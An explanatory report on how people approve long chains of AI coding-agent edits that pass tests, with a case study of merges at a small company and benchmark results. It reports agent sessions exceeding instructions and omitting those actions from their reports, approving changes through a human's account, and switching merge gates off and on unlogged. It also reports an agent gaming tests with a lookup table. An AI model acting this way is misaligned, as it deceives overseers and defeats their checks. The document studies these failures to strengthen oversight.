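# Human approval of chains of AI code edits that each pass automated tests

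## How a chain of AI edits reaches a person for approval

Software teams have long reviewed changes to a program before putting them to use. One programmer writes the change, a computer runs automated tests on it, and a second programmer reads it and agrees to add it to the team's shared code. An AI coding agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools, can now do the writing and testing. It can edit files, run the tests, read the results and revise its work until it stops, sometimes over many hours with nobody watching. The reviewer then receives many small changes together, each of which passed its tests, and has to accept or refuse them as a whole.

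An approval, which developers also call a sign-off, is a recorded act of accepting a change. How much assurance it provides depends on what the approver saw and what had already happened to the code.

### One cycle of a coding agent

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program around the model, called the harness, combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model produces a message without a tool request, and then control returns to the user. One such turn can contain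 hundreds of tool calls.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival agent, shows the loop applied to code. Told to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite (the program's automated tests), read the error output, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the new error output is added to the prompt and the agent tries again.

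A test here is a short program that runs part of the software on a known input and compares the output with an expected value. The expected value is a simple example of an oracle, which is what testers call whatever decides whether an output is correct. Test suites are useful largely for catching regressions, where an edit breaks behaviour that worked before. A pass means that every output matched its expected value, but it doesn't show whether untested behaviour works.

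The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message, which in Bolin's example is a single line reporting that the agent has added the file the user asked for. That message is also model output, and the real product is the edited code. Because a prompt has a maximum length, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary when a long session nears the limit. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost in the process. A restriction that someone typed at six in the evening may be gone from the prompt by three in the morning, unless it is also in the file of permanent instructions that the harness loads at the start of every session.

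### From cycles to a chain

Here, an edit is one change to the code that the agent tests as a unit. It may touch several files, and the agent may have repaired several failed attempts before moving on. A chain is a sequence of edits, each starting from the code the previous one left. Each edit produces a new revision, which is one exact state of the code with an identifier that changes whenever the code does.

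Chains of edits grow long because users can give the agent a goal to reach before it stops, or arrange for it to start without them. In the simplest arrangement in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a person types each request, the model decides when it has finished, and the person checks the result. A user can instead set a goal, such as a number of tests passed. Each time the agent is about to stop, a second model checks whether it has met the goal and, if not, sends it back to work, up to a maximum number of turns. Schedules and outside events can also start the work with no human present. One of Anthropic's sample instructions has the agent look for new bug reports every hour and keep working until it has dealt with each one.

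Anthropic recommends test results as goals because a machine can check them without judgement. An agent given such a goal keeps working until the tests pass or it reaches its cap, so the tests have almost always passed by the time the chain of edits reaches the approver.

Some companies already use agents overnight as a matter of routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) mentions Nuro, a developer of self-driving technology, whose research agents run overnight and have finished work ready for review by morning.

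In a constructed example, a clinic runs an online service through which patients book appointments. One evening a product manager asks a coding agent to let patients move their own appointments and to text them a reminder the day before. The manager reads the agent's plan and approves it. Overnight the agent makes 50 edits, running the whole test suite after each one, and every test passes each time. Edits 1 to 12 change the database that holds the appointments, 13 to 28 change the rules about who may book which slot, 29 to 41 rebuild the calendar page that patients use, and 42 to 50 add the reminders. Some of the edits add tests or alter existing ones. In the morning one engineer, who has not seen the plan, receives a request to approve the result.

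The baseline is the last revision that a person examined and accepted. Here it is revision 0, which the engineer accepted the previous afternoon. The service's code is now at revision 50. The test suite has run on every revision in between, but no person has looked at any of them.

### From a chain to a pull request

The request the engineer finds will usually be a pull request, a proposal to change a shared codebase, with a page where tests run and reviewers comment. Adding the change to the codebase is called a merge. GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code, introduced its pull request in 2008 and has observed that nearly every agentic coding tool still sends its work through the same merge step.

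If the agent puts all its work into one pull request, the engineer sees a diff, a line-by-line comparison of revision 0 with revision 50. The diff shows only the net result, so if edit 9 added something and edit 35 removed it, neither change appears, although the list of saved steps may still record both.

The alternative is a stack, an ordered series of pull requests in which each builds on the one below. GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) announced the feature on 30 July 2026, and it became generally available on 6 October, according to Copes, in *GitHub Stacked PRs*. GitHub's *About stacked pull requests* points out that when an agent finishes one task and starts the next on top of it, the sequence maps directly onto a stack, with one pull request per task. The booking work would become four pull requests, for the database, booking rules, calendar page and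 reminders. Each shows only its own changes, and GitHub argues that people review small pull requests faster and are less likely to skim them.

A gate is a platform-enforced rule that blocks a merge until certain conditions are met, typically that specified tests have passed and a set number of reviewers have approved. Under the rules in GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, every pull request in a stack must meet the conditions of the codebase that the stack will finally join. Once they all do, merging the top one also merges the rest in a single operation. All 50 edits can therefore be merged with one click, whether they arrive as one pull request or four.

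Because of the division, someone reviewing the calendar layer compares it with the proposed booking rules beneath it, not with the service patients use today. A fault that arises only from the calendar and the rules together may be hard to spot in either diff. GitHub runs its checks on each pull request in the stack, so if the agent uploads each layer only after finishing it, GitHub tests only revisions 12, 28, 41 and 50. The evidence that the other 46 revisions passed is then in the agent's session log, which the engineer may never open.

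### Where a person can act

The merge is the most familiar place for a human decision, but a person can step in earlier or later.

The first thing a person can approve is the plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a setting in which the agent reads files, explores and writes a proposal, normally with edits to the source blocked until the user accepts it. The user can rewrite the proposal in a text editor, send it back for more work, or accept it. A user who accepts it also chooses whether to review each edit individually or let the agent proceed without asking. A plan is easy to change because it is short and comes before any code exists. But it describes intentions, so the clinic's manager, who approved the idea of letting patients move appointments, could not have approved the way edit 17 would carry it out.

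A person can approve individual actions while the agent works. Claude Code's manual setting stops the agent for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Over 50 edits, that could easily mean hundreds of prompts, and nobody at the clinic is awake to answer them. Even when people are present, they may not give the prompts much thought. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of plans.

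Anthropic has since made auto mode the default. The change began with new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, and in recent versions of Claude Code it applies to interactive terminal sessions on every plan. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions in the person's place and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking a human. The classifier guards against an agent deleting a database or publishing private files. It does not check whether two patients can now book the same slot, so the engineer can infer little about the quality of the code from a night without blocks. Anthropic advises against treating auto mode as a replacement for review on sensitive operations.

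The next step is the merge, where the platform's rules apply. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when Copilot, GitHub's own agent, opens a pull request in a repository that requires approvals, the approval of the person who set the task does not count, and another reviewer must approve. This gives the review some independence, meaning separation between those who produce a change and those who check it. At the clinic, a similar rule would stop the manager from approving the overnight work, so the engineer has to approve it.

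That other reviewer no longer has to be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval toward the required number. Administrators can limit the setting to certain files, and any later change to the code cancels Copilot's approval. If a team has turned the setting on, meeting the approval requirement does not by itself show that a person approved the change.

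The last opportunity for human approval is the release, when the merged code goes into use. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a project that relied heavily on approval at this stage. Coding agents built a platform for a healthcare practice under an operator who had no formal training in software engineering and could not have checked the code line by line. She approved or revised each proposed approach before the work began. The changes then went through tests and a review by a separate agent, then to staging, a private copy of the system where she could try the new page or workflow herself. Nothing reached real users without her explicit approval.

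Staging worked well for behaviour the operator could observe, but it did not help with hidden properties such as whether a backup was usable. For those she depended on automated monitors, several of which turned out to check only that intermediate steps had occurred, not that a usable backup existed. Ferris and Bonilla studied one operator and one platform, and they do not argue that the workflow reduced defects. Their case does show that someone who cannot read the code can still have real control over a release if the things that matter can be observed without reading it.

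The clinic in the example has no such stage, and its system releases merged code automatically at noon. The only human acts between revision 0 and the patients are the manager's approval of a plan and the engineer's approval of the merge.

### How much now arrives for approval

Agents now draft a large share of the pull requests awaiting approval. More than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026). Agents started 110 million pull requests that month, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the total from humans and agents more than doubled in half a year.

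Around its Cloud Next 2026 conference, Google said that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers then approve it, according to The Deep Dive's *75% Of Google's New Code Now AI-Generated*. "AI-generated" code can include suggestions that a programmer accepts while typing, so the share of changes that agents wrote from start to finish may be lower.

The most current source on the reviewers' view is a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, which Kerner (2026) reported in November in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*. Of the 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe who took part, 325 finished the questionnaire. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that human reviewers are overloaded. The answers are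 respondents' impressions, not measurements, but GitHub's counts are consistent with them on volume.

Half of the respondents said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown larger. These effects multiply, so a team with 25% more pull requests, each 25% longer, would have 56% more to read. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote.

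In the same survey, 82% said that people still check all or most of the code that AI writes by hand before merging it, though how closely they look varies. Some 58% said that they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. For that 11%, human review largely repeats the automated tests. Few organisations can find out which faults get through, since only 22% of respondents said that theirs tracks escaped defects, the faults that reach users after every check has passed.

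Kerner also reports answers to the question of who is accountable for how code behaves in use when one agent writes it, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change, and only 14% named the person who approved it. At the clinic, the requester is the manager, who read a plan, and the approver is the engineer, who has 50 edits to deal with before noon.

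## Settling what one approval certifies

When the clinic's engineer clicks "Approve", GitHub records the account, the revision it approved, the state of the review and the time. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, points out that companies use this record to prove that someone other than the author looked at the change. The record proves this only if a person was using the account. At Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is technical lead, agents had been approving his colleagues' changes through his account.

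Other people take the approval to mean even more. The product manager may think it means that somebody read the code. A patient who arrives to find someone else booked into the same slot would assume that somebody had at least judged the booking rules fit for use. One approval can stand for six or more claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Record that supports it | What the record leaves open |
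|---|---|---|
| This account approved the change | The platform's review entry | Who or what was using the account |
| A person decided to accept it | An approval through a login that no agent can use | How much thought went into the decision |
| A person read every line | The reviewer's own statement | Whether the statement is true, and whether the reader understood the code |
| The tests passed on this exact revision | The test run's revision identifier, start time, finish time and result | What the tests covered |
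| The submitter may legally contribute the code | A Signed-off-by line | Whether the submitter is right about where the code came from |
| The change is fit for use | No single record; tests, trials and reviewers' findings each support part of it | Whatever nobody tried |

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. An engineer can read every line of revision 50 and approve it before the tests have finished. A change can pass every test, with a person's full consent, and still contain code that nobody had the right to copy. GitHub's entry also names only the last revision of a chain, so the engineer's approval would apply only to revision 50, not to the 49 before it.

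### The right to contribute the code

Open-source projects have kept a separate record of the legal claim since the mid-2000s. A contributor accepts the Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin*, a short statement, by adding "Signed-off-by" and their name and email address to the description of a change. In the simplest case, the contributor certifies that they wrote the code, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence. The mail program OfflineIMAP's copy of the same text, the *Developer's Certificate of Origin*, also lets the contributor certify instead that the change builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence, or that they received it from someone who made the same certification and have not modified it.

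None of this concerns whether the code works or whether anyone has tested or read it, so a contributor could truthfully sign off on a change that wipes the user's disk.

The change history of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses Signed-off-by lines to show who vouched for a patch's origin and Reviewed-by lines to show who vouched for having reviewed it. A small documentation patch from July 2026 by the developer Christian Brauner is typical. It has his Signed-off-by line, three Reviewed-by lines from other developers, and a second Signed-off-by line from Jonathan Corbet, who handles the kernel's documentation and passed the patch on.

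The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars agents from adding Signed-off-by lines, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add the line personally and take full responsibility. Signing off on AI-generated code in the kernel therefore includes a duty to read it, which the DCO's own wording doesn't contain. The companion page, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, tells contributors to submit only what they understand and can defend. If they submit code that they don't understand or can't defend, maintainers (the developers who look after each part of the kernel) may reject it without detailed review.

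The line is weak evidence that any of this happened. It is plain text, and git, the program that stores the kernel's history, adds it automatically if a person or an AI agent includes a two-character option. The rule depends on contributors following it, but a maintainer who suspects that someone hasn't can ask questions that only a person who understands the patch could answer.

The kernel's attempt to label AI-assisted work went badly. Under the first version of the policy, contributors were to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the agent and its model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, the patch described above, cut this to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner argued that naming models gave free advertising to proprietary software companies and added little useful information. Corbet, who circulated the patch, mentioned in the same thread that at least one maintainer was stripping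 the tags before applying patches. Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, defended the tag in a July discussion about removing it, because he wanted to know when someone had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly.

By October he had changed his mind. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, had proposed dropping the requirement, and Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the figures behind the proposal. About 10% of the 18,533 changes in the release then under test had the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement and others ignored it. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) thought the removal was certain to go ahead. The current version of the policy no longer mentions the tag.

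Maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but they agreed that contributors could explain it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, instead of in the permanent changelog. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that quotes the decision, objects that nobody will be able to tell later whether a serious defect came from AI-written code. That is a real loss, but the tag had already stopped preventing it, because most AI-assisted changes were probably untagged and an investigator could infer almost nothing from a missing tag.

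### What auditors and standards ask for

Companies that sell software often have to prove to outsiders that they control changes to it. Many do so through SOC 2, an audit of how a service company protects its customers' data. Auditors use the *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Under criterion CC8.1, which covers software changes, companies should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, according to Manji's summary, but the criterion does not prescribe review by two people.

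The institute revised the accompanying guidance, the "points of focus", in 2022. *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, treats it as critical under the revised guidance that nobody can approve or test their own work. But points of focus are not criteria. AAFCPAs (2023), another accounting firm, describes them as considerations that could apply to a company's controls. A company therefore has some freedom to choose its evidence for CC8.1. Bashi AI chose to offer a GitHub approval from someone other than the author, so it had to be able to show what that approval meant.

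PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, is more specific. Version 4 requires a company to review software it writes or commissions before release, to find and correct vulnerabilities. The review may be automated. If it is manual, the reviewer must know code-review techniques and secure coding and must not be the author, and management must review and approve the change before release. The standard thus separates review by a competent second person from the decision to accept the change, while a single click on GitHub combines them.

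SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, grades how an organisation handles its source code. Its rules apply to branches, which are named lines of development within a codebase. A protected branch is one on which the platform enforces a gate. At Level 3 of SLSA's Source track, the platform must enforce the organisation's technical controls on the branches it names and supply evidence that it did. Level 4 also requires two trusted persons to review every change to a protected branch, so that no one can alter the software alone. An early version of SLSA defined trusted persons as the people with authority to maintain the project, and strong authentication as a login that "maps back to a specific person". If an agent uses an engineer's login, even a perfectly secure one, the login no longer reliably identifies who acted.

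### Twelve weeks of merges at Bashi AI

Bashi AI makes software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit reports for lenders. Its engineering team is Manji and two software engineers. In the autumn of 2026, Manji was running many Claude Code sessions in parallel. One kept track of the work and ran the merges, another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and others wrote code. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and all used Manji's, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the rules of the gate.

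Manji studied all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October, and he associates 657 of them with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author. The other 428 came from his account without a marker, and he infers that agents were involved because his agent sessions opened nearly all his pull requests. He could test this inference on the 342 pull requests with surviving session transcripts, and he found the agent's command for 330 of them.

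The gate required an approval from an account other than the author's and a pass on a named test run. To find out whether it had worked, Manji left the platform's enforcement aside and recomputed the result for every merge from the stored records. A merge qualified if it met two conditions:

- Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact revision that was then merged. This had to be that reviewer's latest review, and nobody could have cancelled it.
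- The latest run of the required test on that revision to start before the merge had also finished before it, and had passed.

The timing matters because a test that passes ten minutes after a merge cannot have been a reason for allowing the merge. Manji also fetched every attempt at each test. GitHub returns only the latest attempt by default, so a later pass could have hidden an earlier failure.

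Up to 27 September, administrators could skip the approval and usually did. Excluding pull requests from a bot that updates outside libraries, 103 of 391 merges in that period qualified. Over the next five days, the rule applied, but the team switched it off for individual merges, and 41 of 59 qualified. From 3 October enforcement stayed on, and all 263 merges into the main branch qualified.

That is a perfect record by the usual standard, but for 71 of the 263, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and according to the transcripts, an agent session submitted every one. In 57 of those cases the change also carried an agent's marker, so agents had both built and approved it, while GitHub's records listed two people, an engineer and the technical lead. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached the live version of the product.

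Manji himself decided to accept some of those 71 changes and had a session pass on his decisions. He left the others to sessions that he had told to review the code critically. He didn't record which were which, and GitHub's entries are identical in both cases. A script submitted most of the approvals, each only after every check on the revision had passed. When Manji delegated the decision, the approval therefore added nothing to the test results beyond whatever the session's own review contributed.

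We also can't assume that people alone approved the remaining 192. Those approvals came from the engineers' accounts, and Manji had no transcripts from their machines. One of the two engineers told him that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the reviews. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post, but usually reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line".

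The study covers one company with three engineers, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. Its author directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to record and manages the two people he surveyed. He wrote the paper with AI assistance, and no auditor has assessed his evidence. The 27% figure therefore does not measure how common such approvals are elsewhere. But the counts come from GitHub's records and saved transcripts, and his main finding reflects badly on him, so there is little reason to suspect he inflated it. Any team whose agents can log in as people would have the same weakness.

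### Approvals that no longer match the code

An approval is stale if the code has changed since the reviewer gave it. Git makes this easy to detect because it computes each revision's identifier from the revision's contents and history. GitHub can cancel an approval automatically when a new revision arrives. On Bashi AI's protected branches, it cancelled 106 approvals from 28 September, on 84 of 332 pull requests (about a quarter).

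Only 26 of those cancellations followed new work added on top of the approved revision. In 29 cases someone had brought the branch up to date with main, and in 51 someone had rewritten the branch's history so that it no longer included the approved revision. Reviewers then approved 83 of the 84 pull requests again before the merge. The engineer who uses review agents found this "close to zero effort" where the diff had not changed, and thought such reviews added little. A renewed approval has a new time and the right identifier, but the reviewer may not have looked at the code again. Cancelling approvals is still worthwhile, because otherwise the 26 additions of new work could have been merged under approvals that predated them.

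An incident on 14 October shows what happens when nothing cancels outdated approvals. Agents had rebuilt part of the product's interface as a stack of eight pull requests, and one engineer approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review of each. Two minutes later, the session in charge ran a single command that merged each of the upper seven into the one below it, from the top down, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the pull request below, so by the time the command reached that pull request, its approval applied to an earlier revision. For six of the seven, tests of the new revision started between 8 and 11 minutes after the merge, and all six passed.

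No rule forbade this, because Bashi AI's gate covered only the main branch and the branch that feeds the live product, and these merges went into the agents' working branches. When the combined change reached the main branch, the gate worked as designed. GitHub cancelled the engineer's approval of the bottom pull request, the engineer approved the new revision 34 minutes after the last of the seven merges, and the tests passed before the revision was merged. That last approval covered 1,325 changed lines in 56 files. Manji considers it reasonable to put a stack together first and apply the gate only to the result, but the approval of the whole then can't rely on the earlier reviews. Each of those eight reviews covered one layer, so they are no evidence that anyone considered how the layers behave together.

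The clinic's engineer could easily make the same mistake with the four layers of the booking work. If the engineer approves each layer separately and the agent then combines them into one pull request, approving that pull request will look like a formality, but it is the only approval that covers the code patients will use.

Records of tests can also be wrong. On 1 October, while enforcement was off for some urgent security repairs, the script that merged Bashi AI's pull requests was the only check left. After someone reran a failed test, the script read a summary of the pull request's status instead of the result of the required test. It merged four pull requests, and the company's log recorded them as passing. Three had failed, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch, so the four changes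 may have been harmless, but anyone who relied on the log would have wrongly believed they had passed.

Some approvals come with conditions. On 16 October, one of the engineers approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", which was to fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub has no category for conditional approvals, so it recorded two ordinary ones. Both changes were merged through Manji's account with the condition unmet, because the gate counts approvals and does not check the text of the review. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to make the repair for one of them.

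### Written instructions and enforced rules

People who run agents usually begin by telling them what not to do. On 19 August, Manji's team started a research session with an explicit instruction to report and take no action. The session merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The team found out through a routine query because the session's report had omitted these actions.

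Manji turned such lessons into standing rules, which later sessions read from a file. Of the 45 rules he wrote between 21 September and 8 October, technical mechanisms fully enforced 3 and partly enforced 7. The other 35 existed only as text. He did not measure how often sessions obeyed the rules, so these counts are not evidence that written rules usually fail, but they do show that a team may technically enforce only a small part of its policy.

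*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) covers the same project before and after its process rules were enforced. Weber, a professor at the University of St. Gallen, used a coding agent to build an exam-grading program and wrote none of the code herself. Her process required a written specification before each piece of work, and accompanying tests. On the fifth day she added a requirement that every change go through a pull request, but nothing enforced it yet, and the agent bypassed it that same day while repairing a set of faulty screens. Only 5 of that day's 39 code changes had a specification, and eight revisions of the user interface had no test. The lapse was obvious in the history afterwards, but nobody noticed it at the time.

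The next day she added a technical block that stopped the agent from writing directly to the main branch. Of the 27 code changes that followed, 26 had a test and 22 had a specification, so the share with a specification rose from 13% to 81%. Weber and her colleagues rightly call this anecdotal. It comes from one developer on one project who had just been badly surprised, which would make anyone more careful, and repairing broken screens in a hurry is not typical work. The block also only forced the agent to stop at a point where a person could see that a specification was missing. It did not check for specifications, and 5 of the 27 changes still went through without one.

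A gate has the same weakness as a written instruction if the agent can switch it off. Agent sessions at Bashi AI could do so because Manji's account had administrator rights. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency procedure, the merge script turned off enforcement before each merge and turned it back on immediately afterwards. Agent sessions made every change to the gate's settings that Manji found in his transcripts. GitHub shows only the current settings, and the company's subscription didn't include access to the full log, so an auditor checking the settings on 16 October would have found the gate properly configured and no sign there that it had ever been off.

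### Approvals in an agent's own name

GitHub's setting that counts Copilot's approval, introduced on 1 September 2026, at least records that approval under Copilot's name, so nobody will mistake it for a colleague's. Bashi AI's agents left records that looked like a person's approval, and no later analysis could fully distinguish them from approvals people had given.

The setting is still in public preview. Every Copilot review now assesses whether the pull request is ready for approval, but this assessment does not affect the approval gate. Copilot's approvals count towards the gate only if an administrator allows them to. Administrators can allow this for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository.

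The clinic could limit Copilot to certain files, so that it can approve changes to the wording of reminders but only people can approve changes to the booking rules. If the clinic let Copilot approve changes to every file and required only one approval, a chain of 50 edits could reach patients without anyone opening it. The manager's approval of the plan would then be the only human act in the process. Some teams may accept that for some code, depending on how far agents' reviews can replace people's.

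### Making an approval mean something definite

The platform offers remedies for most of what went wrong at Bashi AI. Manji had so far tried only one of the measures he recommends, the repair to the merge script, and three days after the study ended his agents were still using his account. The procedure below is sensible advice based on observed failures, but nobody has yet shown how well it works.

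**An approval should apply to one specific revision.** The record should identify the revision the reviewer approved and the one that was merged, and show when the test run between them started and finished. The tool that performs the merge should read the required test's result on that exact revision, never a summary. It can also tell GitHub which revision it expects to merge, as Bashi AI's script did, so that the merge fails if a late change has arrived.

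**An approval should lapse when the code changes.** GitHub offers this as an option on protected branches. Another option requires someone other than the person who made the latest change to approve it, which stops an agent from adding a last edit and approving it through the same account. Approvals of individual layers should count as evidence only if the working branches beneath the main one have the same rules. Otherwise, only the approval of the final, combined revision should count. A reviewer whose approval depends on a further change should use GitHub's "request changes" and approve once that change is made, because GitHub counts a conditional approval as a full one.

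**Agents need their own identities.** A separate account for each agent role makes it possible to tell an agent's actions from a person's, but it is not enough. On GitHub, permission to open pull requests includes permission to review them, so an agent with its own account could still supply the missing approval. Manji addresses this with a code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for which parts of the code. If the file lists only people and the gate requires a code owner's approval, agents can comment and review without satisfying the gate. This works only if the people listed also keep their own logins away from their agents. A review note that "Manji decided this" is not evidence of a person's approval if an agent can write it.

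**Only people should be able to change the gate's settings**, through accounts that no agent session can use. Each change needs an entry with the time, the person and the reason, kept somewhere the platform's current settings cannot overwrite. CC8.1 has provisions for emergencies, and Manji notes that an auditor would treat approval after the event under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval at all. Recomputing the result from time to time, as he did, is also worthwhile because it catches merges made while the gate was off and merges to branches it did not cover. For 786 pull requests he needed about a thousand requests to GitHub, which a computer can make on a schedule.

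**Teams should write down what an approval means.** They seldom do, though it takes almost no effort. At Bashi AI, according to the engineer who uses review agents, an approval meant that a person had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change. In the exam-grading project, it meant that the tests had passed and that Weber had watched the program work on real data. She did not review the code line by line, and nothing in her process implied that she had. Either meaning can be reasonable if the people who rely on the approval know which one applies.

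A general policy will not cover every case, so the reviewer should also write a few sentences with each approval of a long chain. The clinic's engineer might enter the following at half past eleven:

> I approve revision 50 for release at noon. The full test suite passed on this revision at 06:12. I read edits 13 to 28, which change the booking rules, line by line, and moved three test appointments on the calendar page. I have not read edits 1 to 12 or 29 to 50, and am relying on the tests for those.

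The manager will learn from this that nobody has looked at the changes to the database of every patient's appointments, and will have half an hour to decide whether that is acceptable.

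## Judging what passing tests show about one edit

For 34 of the 50 edits, the clinic's engineer would rely on the tests alone. How safe that is depends on what passing the tests shows, which is easiest to see with a single edit.

Suppose the plan lets patients move an appointment "up to the day before" if the new slot is free. In edit 17, the agent writes this as a rule that allows the move if the new slot is free and at least 24 hours remain before the appointment. It adds two tests, both with a free slot. One checks that the service allows the move with 48 hours left, and the other checks that it refuses with 2 hours left. Both pass.

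### What a pass means

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) defines a test suite as a finite set of pairs, each made up of an input and an oracle. An input can be a series of actions. A pass covers only the inputs in the set.

The specification, the full statement of what the program should do, nearly always covers more inputs than the test suite. If patients can book up to 30 days ahead and the service counts time in whole hours, edit 17's rule can receive 721 values for the time left. The new slot is either free or taken, so there are 1,442 possible combinations, and the tests cover two of them.

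Many different programs can therefore pass the same suite. A program that doesn't check whether the new slot is free would pass both of edit 17's tests, and so would one that lets patients move appointments until three hours beforehand. Passing rules out only programs that get at least one of the two tested cases wrong.

Adding inputs helps only if someone can tell what the correct output is. Testers call the difficulty of doing so the oracle problem. Anyone who understands the booking rule can work out its output by hand, but nobody can do that for a program that forecasts how many patients will miss their appointments next month. Testers can sometimes check a relation between outputs instead, for example that listing the same patients in a different order doesn't change the forecast. A coding agent that writes its own tests usually supplies the expected values too, and it's possible that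 nobody has checked them.

### Behaviour that no test checks

Even large test suites can miss whole areas of behaviour. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Claude Opus 4.6 had written its 186,000 lines under human supervision. The compiler passed a widely used suite of more than 900 programs in the language C, but only 83.3% of 299 further tests. In nearly all the failures, it accepted source code that breaks the rules of C, for example by defining the same variable twice. The original suite had tested only whether valid code runs correctly.

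Edit 17 has a similar hole, because neither test tries to move a patient into a slot that someone else has taken.

Some tests check almost nothing. In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik (2026) classified changes that coding agents made to test files in open-source pull requests and found that 80.2% had weak or no explicit oracles. A test without an oracle passes as long as the program doesn't crash. Banik judged the tests by the form of their code, so some may check more than they appear to. Still, the number of test files in a pull request shouldn't reassure an approver.

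### Tests that repeat the code's mistake

A patient has an appointment at four on Tuesday afternoon and tries to move it at five on Monday afternoon. Under the plan, this is the day before, so the service should probably allow the change. With edit 17, the service refuses it because the appointment is only 23 hours away.

More tests from the same agent wouldn't catch this. The agent took "the day before" to mean 24 hours, so it would write a test that expects a refusal, and the test would pass. Sion and April describe the general problem, which is that the builder derives both the program and the tests from its own interpretation of the specification. If that interpretation is wrong, the program can pass the tests even though both are wrong.

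The engineer, who hasn't seen the plan, could read edit 17 and its tests line by line and find nothing wrong. The manager could answer the question in a minute but doesn't know it exists.

### Code fitted to the tests

An agent that may stop once the tests pass can finish with code that satisfies the tests but not the request. Zhao and colleagues built SpecBench to measure this gap. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent writes a whole program from a specification. The programs range from a reader for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to the core of an operating system, at about 110,000.

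The agent can see and run one test suite, which tests each feature separately. A second suite, which the agent never sees, tests the features in combination without adding requirements. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test requires all three in a single query. The researchers subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the gap.

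Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap, a measure of the bad cases, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a loose guide to the gap on any one task.

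In the most blatant case, which involved another C compiler, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table and wrote a program that looked up the answers. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that chose between the candidates kept the lookup table because it passed more of the visible tests.

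Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. Deliberate exploits were rare in their results, although the name suggests cheating. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. One such database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. A program that fails both suites can also have a gap of zero.

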